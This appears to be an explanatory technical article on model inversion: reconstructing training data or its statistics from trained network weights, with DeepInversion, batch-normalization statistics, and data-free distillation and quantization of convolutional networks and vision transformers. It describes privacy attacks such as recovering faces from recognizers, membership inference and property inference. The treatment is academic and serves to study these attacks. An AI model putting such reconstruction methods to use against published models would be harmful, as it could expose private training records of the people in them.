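# Recovering Training-Distribution Information from Network Weights, and What It Means for Interpretation Without Data

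## What it means to recover data from a trained network

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. An image classifier, for instance, passes an image x through a stack of layers and returns a probability for each class. Training usually uses gradient descent, which compares the output with the correct label y over many examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The parameters stay fixed after training. The layers also compute intermediate values, called activations, which exist only while the network is processing an input.

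Training examples might be photographs from the web, scans of handwritten digits, or hospital records. Statisticians treat them as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, which gives high probability to the kind of input the developers collected and almost none to inputs like television static. The distribution is distinct from the particular examples drawn from it. For instance, two teams could draw sets of handwritten digits from the same distribution and have no images in common.

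Developers often publish a network's parameters but not its training data. Anyone who has the parameters can still search for inputs that resemble the missing data, and the results are sometimes good enough to train another network on. This search is called model inversion.

### The inversion objective

Training looks for parameters θ that make the loss L(f_θ(x), y) small over the training examples, where f_θ is the network and the loss is a number that grows as the output departs from the label. Inversion keeps the same loss and lets a different quantity move, as Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that reconstruct training data, show by setting the two problems side by side. The analyst freezes the parameters, picks a label y and solves

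minimize over x: L(f(x), y) + R(x)

The added term R(x), the regularizer, penalizes inputs that are implausible under the analyst's prior, meaning whatever they assume about the inputs before looking at the network.

In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) inverted classifiers of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each number starts as a random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the target label is "cat" and the network gives this static a cat probability of 0.1, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 2.3. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, then calculates how the loss would change if each number rose a little. The optimizer moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that lowers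 the loss, and the new image is fed back into the network. Yin and colleagues repeated this 2,000 times for each batch of 256 images. By the end, the cat probability should be high, while the network's parameters remain unchanged.

The loss does not require the image to look like a cat to a person. The images that Yin and colleagues obtained from the classification loss alone were far from realistic, although the network put the examples they display in the intended classes. Training had constrained the network's outputs on photographs, but almost all possible pixel settings are not photographs, so a search with no other guidance can stop at many unrealistic images. A common remedy is an R(x) that combines total variation, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images, with a penalty on large pixel values overall.

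Photographs are generally smooth, and the analyst knew this before examining the weights. Any part of the reconstructed image that comes from assuming smoothness therefore did not come from the network, which complicates any claim that the network "contained" the picture.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers used network inversion, the search for inputs that produce a given output, before they applied it to recovering training data. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trace the method to work by Kindermann and Linden in 1990 and say its early purpose was to understand and visualize what a network does.

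Privacy researchers reached the same idea by studying attacks on models. In 2014 Fredrikson and co-workers studied a linear model that recommended a starting dose of the blood thinner Warfarin from a patient's history, demographics and genetic markers. An attacker who knew the dose and the other facts about a patient could try every possible value of a genetic marker and keep the most probable one. Trying every possibility is infeasible for a face image, which has more than 10,000 unknown pixel intensities. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, therefore used gradient descent instead. They trained three face recognizers on seven photographs of each of 40 people. Their attack started from an all-zero image and took up to 5,000 steps to raise the network's confidence in one person's name, stopping early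 if 100 steps brought no improvement.

Online workers judged the results by comparing each reconstructed face with five photographs and saying which of the five people it was, if any. For the simplest recognizer, which had no hidden layers, the workers were right about 75% of the time, while guessing would have been right a little under 20% of the time. Each reconstruction from that recognizer took 1.4 seconds. The two recognizers with hidden layers gave fainter or blurrier faces and took between 11 and 22 minutes, so it was unclear in 2015 whether the attack would work on the much deeper networks then coming into use.

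In June of the same year, Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published a similar procedure in *Inceptionism* (2015), but their aim was to check what an image classifier had learned. They began with random noise and adjusted it until the network classified it as a banana. They reported that this worked badly by itself and much better once they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in natural images. They concluded that networks trained only to tell images apart also hold quite a bit of the information needed to generate images. Two weeks later they released code in *DeepDream* (2015), and the method is still known by that name.

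### Three things one might recover

"Recovering the training data" can mean several things. Wen and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed definition of data reconstruction or measure of success. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) usefully divides inversion by whether it targets a class, an individual example or the whole distribution.

The objective above most directly targets **a typical input for a class**. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) that inversion of the 2015 kind yields at best an average of the features that characterize a class. Faces were a favourable case because each class was one person, and an average of one person's photographs still looks like that person. When they ran inversion on a CIFAR-10 classifier, where the class "airplane" covers many different airplanes,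 the results were unrecognizable, though the best one, the truck, vaguely resembled an average of all trucks. Stronger regularizers have since produced far better pictures, but a sharp picture of a cat is not evidence that this particular cat was in the training set.

A typical input can still be informative. When Mordvintsev and colleagues used a trained network to synthesize images of dumbbells, the images also showed muscular arms. They suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, the synthesized images exposed a correlation in the training data that the data's owners may not have noticed.

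Recovering **individual training examples** is a stricter goal, because the output has to match one specific image or passage and not just others of its kind. How far this is possible depends on memorization. Wen and colleagues, following Feldman, define an example's memorization as the probability that the trained model predicts its label correctly when the example was in the training set, minus the same probability after retraining without it. The difference may be close to zero for an ordinary photograph of a cat among thousands, but it can be large for an odd or mislabelled one. In one successful attack, Haim and colleagues recovered training images from the weights of certain two-class networks by exploiting a theorem about where gradient descent ends up. Language models and image generators can also reproduce training items verbatim when prompted, which the 2026 survey treats separately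 as training data extraction.

**Properties of the whole distribution.** A complete set of class prototypes would still leave out how common each class was, how much its members vary and which features tend to occur together. *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the ratio of examples in each class as one target of "property inference". According to *GAMIN* (2019), a paper on inversion through queries alone, Ateniese and coauthors introduced this attack. The attacker trains "shadow" networks on data similar to the target's, some of it with the property and some without, and learns to tell the two groups of networks apart. The attack infers whether the property is present and never produces an image. Other methods search for a distribution directly. KEDMI, one of the ten attacks that Wen and colleagues benchmark, fits a mean and a standard deviation,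 whereas earlier attacks fitted a single input. Both kinds of method rely on an outside dataset that resembles the hidden one, so their results are partly corrections to what the attacker already had.

### Neighbouring problems

In membership inference, the attacker has a particular record and tries to determine whether the developers trained the network on it. Wen and colleagues call this a decision problem and reconstruction a search problem, because reconstruction starts without a candidate record.

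A classifier can learn a good deal about what its training data look like while revealing almost nothing about which examples it was trained on. Shokri and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that was 92.8% accurate on new digits, so it had evidently learned much about what digits look like. Yet only 51.7% of the records their attack identified as members of the training set were members, barely better than a coin toss. The figure was 93.5% for a classifier that sorted shopping records into 100 classes and fitted its training set far better than new data. They also point out that the Warfarin inversion worked almost as well for patients outside the training set as for those in it, with a gap of about 4%. The link between genotype and dose holds across the population, so the model would have learned it from other patients.

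Two other problems called "inversion" concern the input that a network is processing or has just processed. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single activation z inside a language model and looks for all inputs x whose activation f(x) lies within a small distance ε of z. If "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" have nearly the same activation, while sentences about other people have distant ones, the activation carries the information that the subject is John and little more. Suhail and colleagues start from a language model's response and look for a prompt that would produce it. In both cases, the input may be a sentence written after the network was trained. Success shows that activations or outputs preserve information about the current input, but the weights may still preserve very little about the training set.

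### Why compression normally needs data

Much of the interest in synthesized inputs came from engineers who wanted to shrink networks to fit on phones. Their three main techniques normally use real examples.

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. In the notation of Yin and colleagues, training adjusts the student's parameters to minimize the sum of KL(p_T(x), p_S(x)) over inputs x in a dataset. Here p_T(x) and p_S(x) are the class probabilities from teacher and student, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are. The teacher's outputs replace labels, but the method still requires a dataset of inputs. Random noise could serve as the inputs, but matching the teacher on noise teaches the student little about real images, such as pictures of cats.

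Pruning deletes parameters by setting them to zero. Engineers commonly retrain the network after each round of deletions to regain lost accuracy, and they may also need examples to judge which parameters matter. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, in extreme cases two or three. Engineers can round the parameters alone without any input, but many schemes also round the activations, and choosing a scale for those requires running some input through the network to see how large they get.

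Lopes, Fenu and Starner (2017), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to train a student network from a teacher without the original dataset. After training the teacher, they passed the real data through it once more, saved a summary of its activations and shipped the summary with the network. The recipient started from noise, optimized inputs until the teacher's activations matched the summary, and trained a student on these inputs. A later survey, *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020), credits them with the first attempt to reconstruct training data from a teacher and recorded statistics.

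On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, a student distilled on real images reached 95.74% accuracy. A student distilled on images reconstructed from only the means and covariances of the teacher's top-layer activations reached 68.75%. Lopes and colleagues explain that many different inputs produce the same top-layer activations, so these statistics constrain the reconstruction too little. Using statistics from all layers raised accuracy to 76.38%, and using a larger record of compressed activations for each pair of layers raised it to 91.24%.

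These students perform respectably, but the method relied on more than the weights. It needed a summary computed from the training data, and its starting noise used the training set's pixel mean and variance. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (2019) therefore objects that the method is not completely data-free. Yin and colleagues avoided the separate summary file by using statistics that many image networks already save in their batch-normalization layers.

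### Reading a mechanism from weights

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's parameters as implementing algorithms that transform activations step by step into an output. A mechanism is a set of the network's components together with the computation they carry out to produce a behaviour. For example, one small network trained on modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face) used a Fourier transform instead of carrying, as a person would. Researchers break a network into parts, propose what each part does and then test the proposal. They are considered to understand a mechanism if they can use that understanding to predict behaviour, including on unfamiliar inputs, or for another practical purpose, such as controlling the network.

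An analyst can sometimes tell what a unit does from its weights alone. For example, a first-layer unit in an image network will respond to vertical edges if its weights are positive on the left of a small patch and negative on the right. In later layers, the weights act on the activations of earlier layers, and which combinations of those activations occur depends on the network's inputs. Researchers therefore usually run a large dataset through the network, record which inputs activate each component, and use these records to build and test their descriptions.

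Model inversion may let an analyst interpret a network without data, by synthesizing inputs from the network itself. A student network trained on synthesized images may score well, which is encouraging but shows only that the images were adequate for teaching. Interpretation needs inputs that activate the same mechanisms as the real ones. If the quality of those inputs depends on a saved summary or a smoothness penalty, they did not come from the weights alone.

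## Batch-normalization statistics as a record of the training data

Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, slide small filters across an image. The responses of one filter at every position make up a channel. Some channels respond more strongly than others, and their relative strengths change as training changes the weights. Batch normalization, a layer that follows most convolutions, puts every channel on a common scale.

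During training the network processes images in batches. For each channel, the layer computes the mean and standard deviation of the responses across the batch, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a scale g and adds a shift b, which gradient descent adjusts along with the weights. After training, a user may submit a single photograph, and there is no batch to average over. The layer therefore keeps running averages of the batch means and variances during training and uses those fixed values from then on. If a filter with weights w gives the response wx to an input x, the normalized output is

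g(wx − m)/s + b

where m is the saved mean and s is the saved standard deviation. (Real implementations save the variance s² and add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

The published file therefore holds four numbers per channel besides the filter's weights. Gradient descent set g and b to lower the loss. The other two, m and s, measure how the channel responded to training images. These measurements take up very little space. Dung, Pham and colleagues (2024) count 9,408 weights in the first layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, in *Sharpness-Aware Data Generation for Zero-shot Quantization*. That layer has 64 filters, so its normalization layer saves 64 means and 64 variances.

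Yin and colleagues describe these numbers as a history of the data the network has seen, at several levels of representation. The word "history" overstates what they record, since the averages leave out which channels were active together, how cats differed from trucks, and everything about individual images. But they come from real training images, and they exist for layers throughout the network.

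### DeepInversion, term by term

Yin and colleagues gave the name DeepInversion to a search that uses this record. With x now standing for a whole batch of images, and y for their assigned labels, the search is

minimize over x: L(f(x), y) + α_tv R_TV(x) + α_2 R_2(x) + α_f R_feature(x)

L is the class loss, and R_TV and R_2 are the smoothness and pixel-size penalties from the previous section, which together form the image prior. Each α is a fixed number that sets how much its term counts. The new term is

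R_feature(x) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − s²_l‖

Here l indexes the layers, μ_l(x) and σ²_l(x) are the channel means and variances that the synthesized batch produces at layer l, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. Suppose a channel has a saved mean of 0.8 and a saved variance of 1.5, while a batch of random static gives 0.1 and 0.2. The optimizer changes the pixels to narrow both gaps, and does so for all the normalized layers at once. Static that happens to get a high cat probability will usually produce very unusual activations in the intermediate layers, which R_feature penalizes.

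Yin and colleagues justify the term by assuming that activations are Gaussian, so that the mean and variance fully determine their distribution. If the real activations have two separate peaks, for example, a batch can match their mean and variance and still lack the peaks.

The term also constrains the batch as a whole rather than each image. A channel that responds to brightness will have a high mean on a snowfield and a low one on a street at night, and the saved mean lies somewhere between. Forcing every image to match it would rule out both scenes. *Data Generation for Hardware-Friendly Post-Training Quantization* (2024) distinguishes methods that match the statistics image by image from those that match them batch by batch, with a batch size limited by available memory. Its own method pools all the synthesized images. Even matching by batch can make the images too alike. Dung and colleagues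 describe a method called DSG that lets the statistics differ by a margin so that the images can vary more.

A student network can also reach a point where it learns nothing more from a fixed set of images. To address this, Adaptive DeepInversion adds a penalty, α_c(1 − JS(p_T(x), p_S(x))), where p_T and p_S are the class probabilities from the teacher and student. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of KL(p_T, M) and KL(p_S, M), where M is the average of p_T and p_S. It is zero when the teacher and student agree exactly, so the penalty is largest for those images. The class loss still ties the teacher's prediction to the assigned label. When that label is "cat", the search therefore moves towards images that the teacher classifies as cats and the student does not.

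### What each term contributed on CIFAR-10

Yin and colleagues measured the value of each term by training students on the synthesized images and comparing the students' accuracies. They used two pretrained teachers, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-34, which are convolutional networks of different designs, and started each student from random parameters. With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Terms in the objective | VGG-11 teaches VGG-11 | VGG-11 teaches ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 teaches ResNet-18 |
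|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss alone | 13.55% | 13.45% | 13.61% |
| + image prior | 36.59% | 39.67% | 29.98% |
| + saved statistics | 84.16% | 83.82% | 91.43% |
| + teacher–student disagreement | 90.78% | 90.36% | 93.26% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 92.34% | 92.34% | 95.42% |

The saved statistics made the largest difference in every column, between 44 and 61 percentage points. Without them, the teacher classified the images as intended, but the student learned very little from them about real photographs. The pattern holds even when the teacher and student have different architectures.

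The table does not show how much the statistics would achieve alone, because Yin and colleagues added the terms cumulatively and never tested the statistics without the image prior. The last step, the adaptive version, changed the student's training data as well as the objective, because it synthesized a new batch after every 50 training steps and added it to the existing set. Yin and colleagues also chose the α values by a grid search for the highest student accuracy. If they measured that accuracy on real images, as they did for the final results, then they needed real data to tune the synthesis, though not to run it.

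The student learned to tell classes apart, such as cats and dogs, by copying the teacher's outputs. The saved statistics helped to find inputs on which those outputs were worth copying, but a list of channel means cannot distinguish a cat from a dog, so 84.16% does not measure the knowledge in the statistics either. The inputs also did not have to be recognizable. In DAFL, Chen and co-workers trained a separate generator network against the teacher. Yin and colleagues call the resulting images unrecognizable, but in their comparison a ResNet-18 trained on them with a ResNet-34 teacher reached 92.22%, slightly more than the 91.43% from their own method, DeepInversion, without the disagreement term.

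On ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the same objective produced detailed pictures of recognizable objects. By then, other researchers were using the saved statistics for quantization, which has much lower requirements for synthetic images.

### ZeroQ and the range of activations

Quantizing a layer's activations to k bits means choosing a range and dividing it into 2^k − 1 equal steps. With 4 bits and a range from 0 to 6, there are 15 steps of 0.4. If an engineer estimates the range from unsuitable inputs and sets it at 0 to 2, every activation above 2 becomes 2. If the estimate is 0 to 60, each step is 4, and rounding removes most of the ordinary variation.

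*ZeroQ* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2020) synthesizes inputs for this purpose by matching means and standard deviations, with no class loss or smoothness penalty. It also treats the input as a layer, with a target mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, because standard preprocessing gives photographs those values. The resulting images have some local structure but need not depict anything. Because the method uses no class loss, it also applies to networks that locate objects in a scene, for which a single class label makes little sense.

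Cai and colleagues used the synthesized images to estimate the range of activations in each layer and to find which layers could tolerate coarse rounding. To measure this tolerance, they quantized one layer at a time and computed the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and altered networks. They then gave more bits to the layers with large divergence, subject to a limit on total size. When they used Gaussian noise as the input, the first three layers of ResNet-50 ranked in the reverse of the order of sensitivity found with real training images. The order found with the synthesized images was close to the real one. Generating 32 of these images took three seconds on eight graphics processors.

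Cai and colleagues also ran the whole quantization procedure with each kind of input, storing weights at 4 bits on average and activations at 8. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.72% to 75.44% with noise as the input, 75.80% with synthesized images and 75.95% with real training images. MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, fell from 73.03% to 66.73% with noise, 68.83% with synthesized images and 69.06% with real ones.

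The synthesized images recovered most of the benefit of real data, but in ResNet-50 that benefit was only half a point. Noise is almost good enough for choosing these ranges, even though it is nearly useless for teaching a student. Success at quantization is therefore weak evidence that an image resembles the training data, and much weaker than success at distillation.

### An average activation without any images

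Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, used no images. Their starting point was that the simplest form of 8-bit rounding reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy from 71.72% to 0.12%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

One cause is that channels with very different weight ranges share a single rounding scale. If one channel has weights between −128 and 128 and another has weights between −0.5 and 0.5, 8-bit rounding turns all the weights in the second channel to zero. Using only the weights, Nagel and colleagues evened out the ranges by multiplying a channel's weights in one layer by a constant and dividing the corresponding weights in the next layer by the same constant. The two changes cancel because the usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

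The other cause is an error that does not average out. Suppose rounding changes a layer's weight matrix from W to W + ε. For an input x, the layer's output then changes by εx, so its average output changes by εE[x], where E[x] is the average input. Subtracting εE[x] from the layer's constant term undoes this shift, but calculating E[x] normally requires running real images through the network.

Batch normalization in the previous layer supplies the answer. Dividing by the standard deviation gave each channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training data, so after the scale and shift it has mean b and standard deviation g (taking g as positive). Nagel and colleagues assume that the result X follows a normal distribution. ReLU then passes on max(0, X), whose average is

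E[max(0, X)] = b Φ(b/g) + g φ(b/g)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. To see why, write X = b + gZ, with Z standard normal. X is positive when Z exceeds −b/g, which happens with probability Φ(b/g) and contributes b times that probability. The values of Z in the same region contribute g times φ(b/g). For a channel with b = 1 and g = 2, the average is 0.69 + 0.70, or about 1.40. If rounding raised the next layer's weight on that channel by 0.02, its output would be too high by about 0.028 on average, and that is the amount to subtract.

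The correction alone raised the 8-bit MobileNetV2 from 0.12% to 52.02%. Evening out the ranges, together with a related adjustment to large constant terms, achieved 70.92% without the correction and 71.19% with it, so the estimated averages added only about a quarter of a point. They added much more when Nagel and colleagues used a cruder fix, cutting off all weights beyond ±15. The 8-bit network then scored 2.55% without the correction and 70.43% with it.

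This formula uses the learned parameters g and b, not the saved m and s. But g and b equal the standard deviation and mean of the activations only because the layer had already standardized each channel using the training data. Without that step, we could not infer the average response to a photograph from g and b.

### Quantizing convolutional networks in 2025 and 2026

The results above date from 2019 and 2020, but Dung and colleagues say that most of the prominent later methods still match batch-normalization statistics. Kim, Kim and Kang (2026), for example, synthesized 5,120 images with a class loss and a statistics penalty, then fine-tuned the quantized network on them. They first presented this method, *SynQ*, at a conference in 2025. The table gives their ImageNet accuracies with weights and activations in every layer quantized to the same number of bits.

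| Network | Full precision | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.47% | 67.90% | 52.02% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.73% | 71.05% | 26.89% |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.03% | 67.27% | 34.21% |

Accuracy falls modestly at 4 bits, by four to seven points, but ResNet-50 loses two thirds of its accuracy at 3 bits. The comparison does not include a network fine-tuned on real images, so it is unclear how much of that loss comes from the synthetic inputs and how much from limiting each number to eight values.

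There is better evidence for one fault in the inputs, which is excess fine-grained noise. Kim and colleagues found that synthesized images, including those from methods that match saved statistics, contain far more of it than photographs do. Filtering out the high frequencies raised the 3-bit accuracy of ResNet-18 from 43.63% to 49.43%, the largest gain from any single part of their method. Like the smoothness penalty, the filter adds the analyst's prior knowledge of photographs, which methods based on saved statistics still needed after years of refinement.

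Other recent scores look much higher. *Zero-shot Quantization* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a survey with some of the same authors, lists the method of Dung and colleagues at 69.72% for a 4-bit ResNet-18 and 67.10% at 3 bits. That method selects synthetic images intended to leave the quantized network in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Better images may explain some of its 15-point lead over SynQ at 3 bits, but the two methods also round differently. Dung and colleagues note that many methods keep the first and last layers at 8 bits even when the rest have only 2, whereas Kim and colleagues quantized all layers equally in SynQ. How a method allocates bits can matter more than which images it uses. ZeroQ scored 69.05% on ResNet-18 when it could vary the number of bits between layers, with an average of 4 per weight, but the survey lists it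 at 26.04% with 4 bits throughout.

The survey also lists SQuant, which uses the network's structure to decide how to round the weights and synthesizes no images. It scores 66.14% at 4 bits, within two points of SynQ, but only 25.74% at 3 bits, about half of SynQ's accuracy. SynQ also fine-tunes the network and SQuant does not, so the difference can't be attributed to the images alone. Still, a good 4-bit network is possible without reconstructing any training data. Recent work, such as *Calibrate in Context* (Hua, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also covers vision transformers, but these networks normalize each input separately and save no averages over the training data.

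### Folding the statistics away

DeepInversion's results are often the basis for saying that a network's weights encode its training data. A routine piece of engineering puts pressure on the word "weights". Once training is over, a batch-normalization layer only multiplies and adds fixed numbers, so engineers can merge it into the convolution before it. Expanding the earlier formula gives

g(wx − m)/s + b = (gw/s)x + (b − gm/s)

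The merged layer therefore needs only a new weight w′ = gw/s and a new constant b′ = b − gm/s. For example, if w = 2, m = 3, s = 4, g = 2 and b = 1, then w′ = 1 and b′ = −0.5. For an input of 5, the original layers give 2 × (10 − 3)/4 + 1 = 4.5, and the merged layer gives 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The two results match for every input. Nagel and colleagues folded their networks this way before quantizing them, and saved g and b for the correction.

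Suppose a developer folds every normalization layer and publishes only the result. The network classifies every image as before, apart from tiny rounding differences. But m and s are no longer in the file, and nobody can work them out from w′ and b′ alone. In the example, w = 1, m = 0, s = 1, g = 1 and b = −0.5 would have produced the same merged layer. Without m and s, R_feature has nothing to compare the synthesized activations with.

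Folding would leave the first two rows of the CIFAR-10 table essentially unchanged, because those searches use only the teacher's outputs and an image prior. The other two rows depend on R_feature, so an analyst with the folded file could not reproduce them by the same method. For a VGG-11 student, the rise from 36.59% to 84.16% therefore depended on statistics that the network does not need to store separately to classify images.

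One can go further by keeping the layers but falsifying their stored statistics. If m and s are replaced with any other values m* and s* (with s* positive), setting the scale to gs*/s and the shift to b + g(m* − m)/s keeps the output the same for every input. DeepInversion would then steer its images towards the false statistics instead of those of the training data. Nagel and colleagues' formula would also fail, because the new scale and shift would no longer describe the activations on real data.

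Yin and colleagues regard batch-normalization statistics as inherent to neural networks, so they count their method as needing no extra data about the training set. This is reasonable for their practical problem, since many published networks include the statistics. But the statistics are similar in kind to the activation summary that Lopes and colleagues released with their teacher network. Both consist of averages recorded while training images ran through the network, and the main difference is that standard training software records batch-normalization statistics automatically. DeepInversion is therefore evidence that the published file contains information about the training distribution. The saved statistics cannot support the stronger claim that the learned weights contain enough information to recover that distribution.

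Folding does not refute the stronger claim either. It removes one record of the training data, and the failure of a method that relied on that record does not show that the network holds no other information about the data. Gradient descent shaped w, g and b on the training data, and their effects survive in w′ and b′. The student trained on images made with only the class loss and image prior reached 36.59%, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so images found without the statistics were still useful for training. An analyst with photographs similar to the training set could run them through the folded network to estimate the means and variances, but the method would then no longer be data-free. Without such photographs, any replacement for R_feature has to come from the learned weights or the analyst's prior.

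## Inverting networks that store no activation statistics

A folded network lacks saved activation statistics because an engineer removed them. Transformers, the design behind language models and many image classifiers, normally don't store these statistics at all, so inverting one is a fairer test of the learned weights.

### Why layer normalization keeps no record

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches. A 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. The network represents each patch as a vector, a list of numbers called features, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Layer normalization works on one vector at a time. It subtracts the mean of the vector's features, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each feature. If a patch has the features 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24,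 so the normalized values before the scale and shift are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Features of 20, 40, 60 and 80 would give the same four values.

Unlike batch normalization, layer normalization never uses a batch. It computes its statistics afresh during inference, as Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Semantic Alignment and Reinforcement for Data-Free Quantization of Vision Transformers*, so training software has no reason to keep a running average. The file still contains the learned scales and shifts, but they do not supply the missing averages. After batch normalization, a channel's shift equals its average over the training images, which Nagel and colleagues relied on. Layer normalization only normalizes the features within one patch relative to each other, so a particular feature can still be high on almost every photograph, whatever its shift.

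DeepInversion's saved-statistics penalty therefore has no target values in a transformer, and designers have had to find other constraints.

### A generator trained against the teacher

One alternative is older than DeepInversion. Chen and co-workers built DAFL in 2019 for convolutional teachers, which did have saved statistics, but its objective makes no use of them. DAFL trains a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image x. The teacher's parameters stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the generator to minimize

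CE(p_T(x), t) − α‖h_T(x)‖₁ − βH(p̄)

The first two terms are averages over a batch. In the first, CE is the usual classification loss and t is the class the teacher considers most likely, so this term favours images that the teacher classifies confidently. In the second, h_T(x) is the teacher's feature vector just before its final layer, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute values of its entries. This term favours large features because Chen and co-workers assumed that real images produce larger features than noise does. In the third, p̄ is the average of the teacher's class probabilities over the batch and H is its entropy. With ten classes, H is 0 if the teacher is certain that every image is a cat and about 2.30 if the average probabilities are equal, so this term stops the generator from producing images of only one class.

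The student then learns to match the teacher on the generated images. DAFL's unrecognizable images brought a student to 92.22% on CIFAR-10, close to DeepInversion's result with the saved statistics. Optimizing pixels with only a class loss and an image prior gave 29.98%, so that gap can be closed without the saved statistics. All three DAFL loss terms depend on activations that folding leaves unchanged, so the method would work equally well on a folded copy of the teacher.

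DAFL still uses more than the weights. Its generator is a convolutional network that enlarges a coarse grid into a full image, so neighbouring pixels are correlated even before training. The entropy term assumes that all classes are equally common, which is true of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class, but would be badly wrong for many medical datasets. DAFL also gives the student new images throughout training. The comparison with 29.98% does not separate the effects of these choices.

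### Constraints from attention

Researchers inverting vision transformers have mostly optimized pixels directly and looked for constraints in the attention layers. In an attention layer, each image patch collects information from the others. The layer gives every patch a weight, and the weights add up to 1. These weights form an attention map when laid out over the image. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and whose final value goes to the classifier.

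PSAQ-ViT, which Li and co-workers published in 2022, was the first data-free quantization method for these networks. They noticed that Gaussian noise produces very similar vectors for all patches, while a photograph produces more varied ones. Their method computes the cosine similarity of every pair of patch vectors u_i and u_j after each attention layer:

u_i · u_j / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

It then estimates the distribution of these similarities and changes the pixels to increase its entropy. If almost every pair has a similarity near 0.9, the distribution is a narrow spike and the entropy is low. In an image of a dog on grass, two dog patches or two grass patches will usually be more alike than a dog patch and a grass patch, which spreads the values out. PSAQ-ViT also uses the class loss and the smoothness penalty. A later variation, *DFQ-ViT* (Tong, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), begins with large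 crops of the image and moves to smaller ones, on the grounds that people recognize overall shapes before details.

In *MimiQ* (2025), Choi, Lee and colleagues found that maps from different heads tend to have the same outlines on photographs, although one head may highlight an object and another its background. The maps were much less alike on synthesized images. To test whether this mattered, Choi and colleagues made images with only the class loss and smoothness penalty, then sorted them by how well the heads agreed. Networks quantized to 4 bits were consistently more accurate after fine-tuning on the high-agreement images than on the low-agreement ones. MimiQ therefore adds a loss that rewards structural similarity between the heads' maps, counting an inverted map as similar.

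SARDFQ, Zhong and colleagues' method, specifies the attention maps more directly. For each head, it draws between one and five Gaussian blobs at random positions and optimizes the image until the class token's attention follows them. It does this only in the second half of the network, where attention tends to concentrate on objects. It also assigns different classes to up to four regions of an image, to avoid large areas with little content.

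All three methods rely on knowledge their designers gained by comparing real images with synthetic ones or from earlier studies of attention. The trained network determines how its attention heads respond to an image, but the assumption that the heads should agree comes from the designers.

### Quantized transformers compared with real images

Zhong and colleagues compared several kinds of image using the same fine-tuning procedure, so the accuracies below differ mainly because of the images. "Bits" is the bit width of both weights and activations. DeiT-B has nearly the same design as ViT-B but a different training recipe, and Swin-B computes attention within small windows.

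| Network and full-precision accuracy | Bits | Gaussian noise | PSAQ-ViT | SARDFQ | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 84.54% | 4 | 0.15% | 36.32% | 51.84% | 68.16% |
| ViT-B | 6 | 55.18% | 76.65% | 79.16% | 81.89% |
| DeiT-B, 81.85% | 4 | 47.20% | 71.75% | 72.17% | 77.07% |
| DeiT-B | 6 | 62.79% | 80.00% | 80.15% | 80.90% |
| Swin-B, 85.27% | 4 | 30.14% | 71.84% | 76.42% | 78.80% |
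| Swin-B | 6 | 67.37% | 82.00% | 83.03% | 82.64% |

At 6 bits, SARDFQ comes within three points of real images on every network and slightly exceeds them on Swin-B. At 4 bits, the shortfall ranges from about 2 points on Swin-B to 16 on ViT-B.

Noise does far worse here than in ZeroQ's experiments on ResNet-50, where it scored only half a point below real images. So quantization is a more demanding test of synthesized images for transformers than for convolutional networks.

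MimiQ's main results look even better. With 8-bit weights and activations, ViT-B scored 85.17% after fine-tuning on synthesized images and 85.13% after fine-tuning on real ones. At 4 bits, it scored 62.91% with synthesized images and 67.81% with real ones. DeiT-B at 4 bits appeared to do much better with synthesized images, scoring 74.10% compared with 64.96% with real ones.

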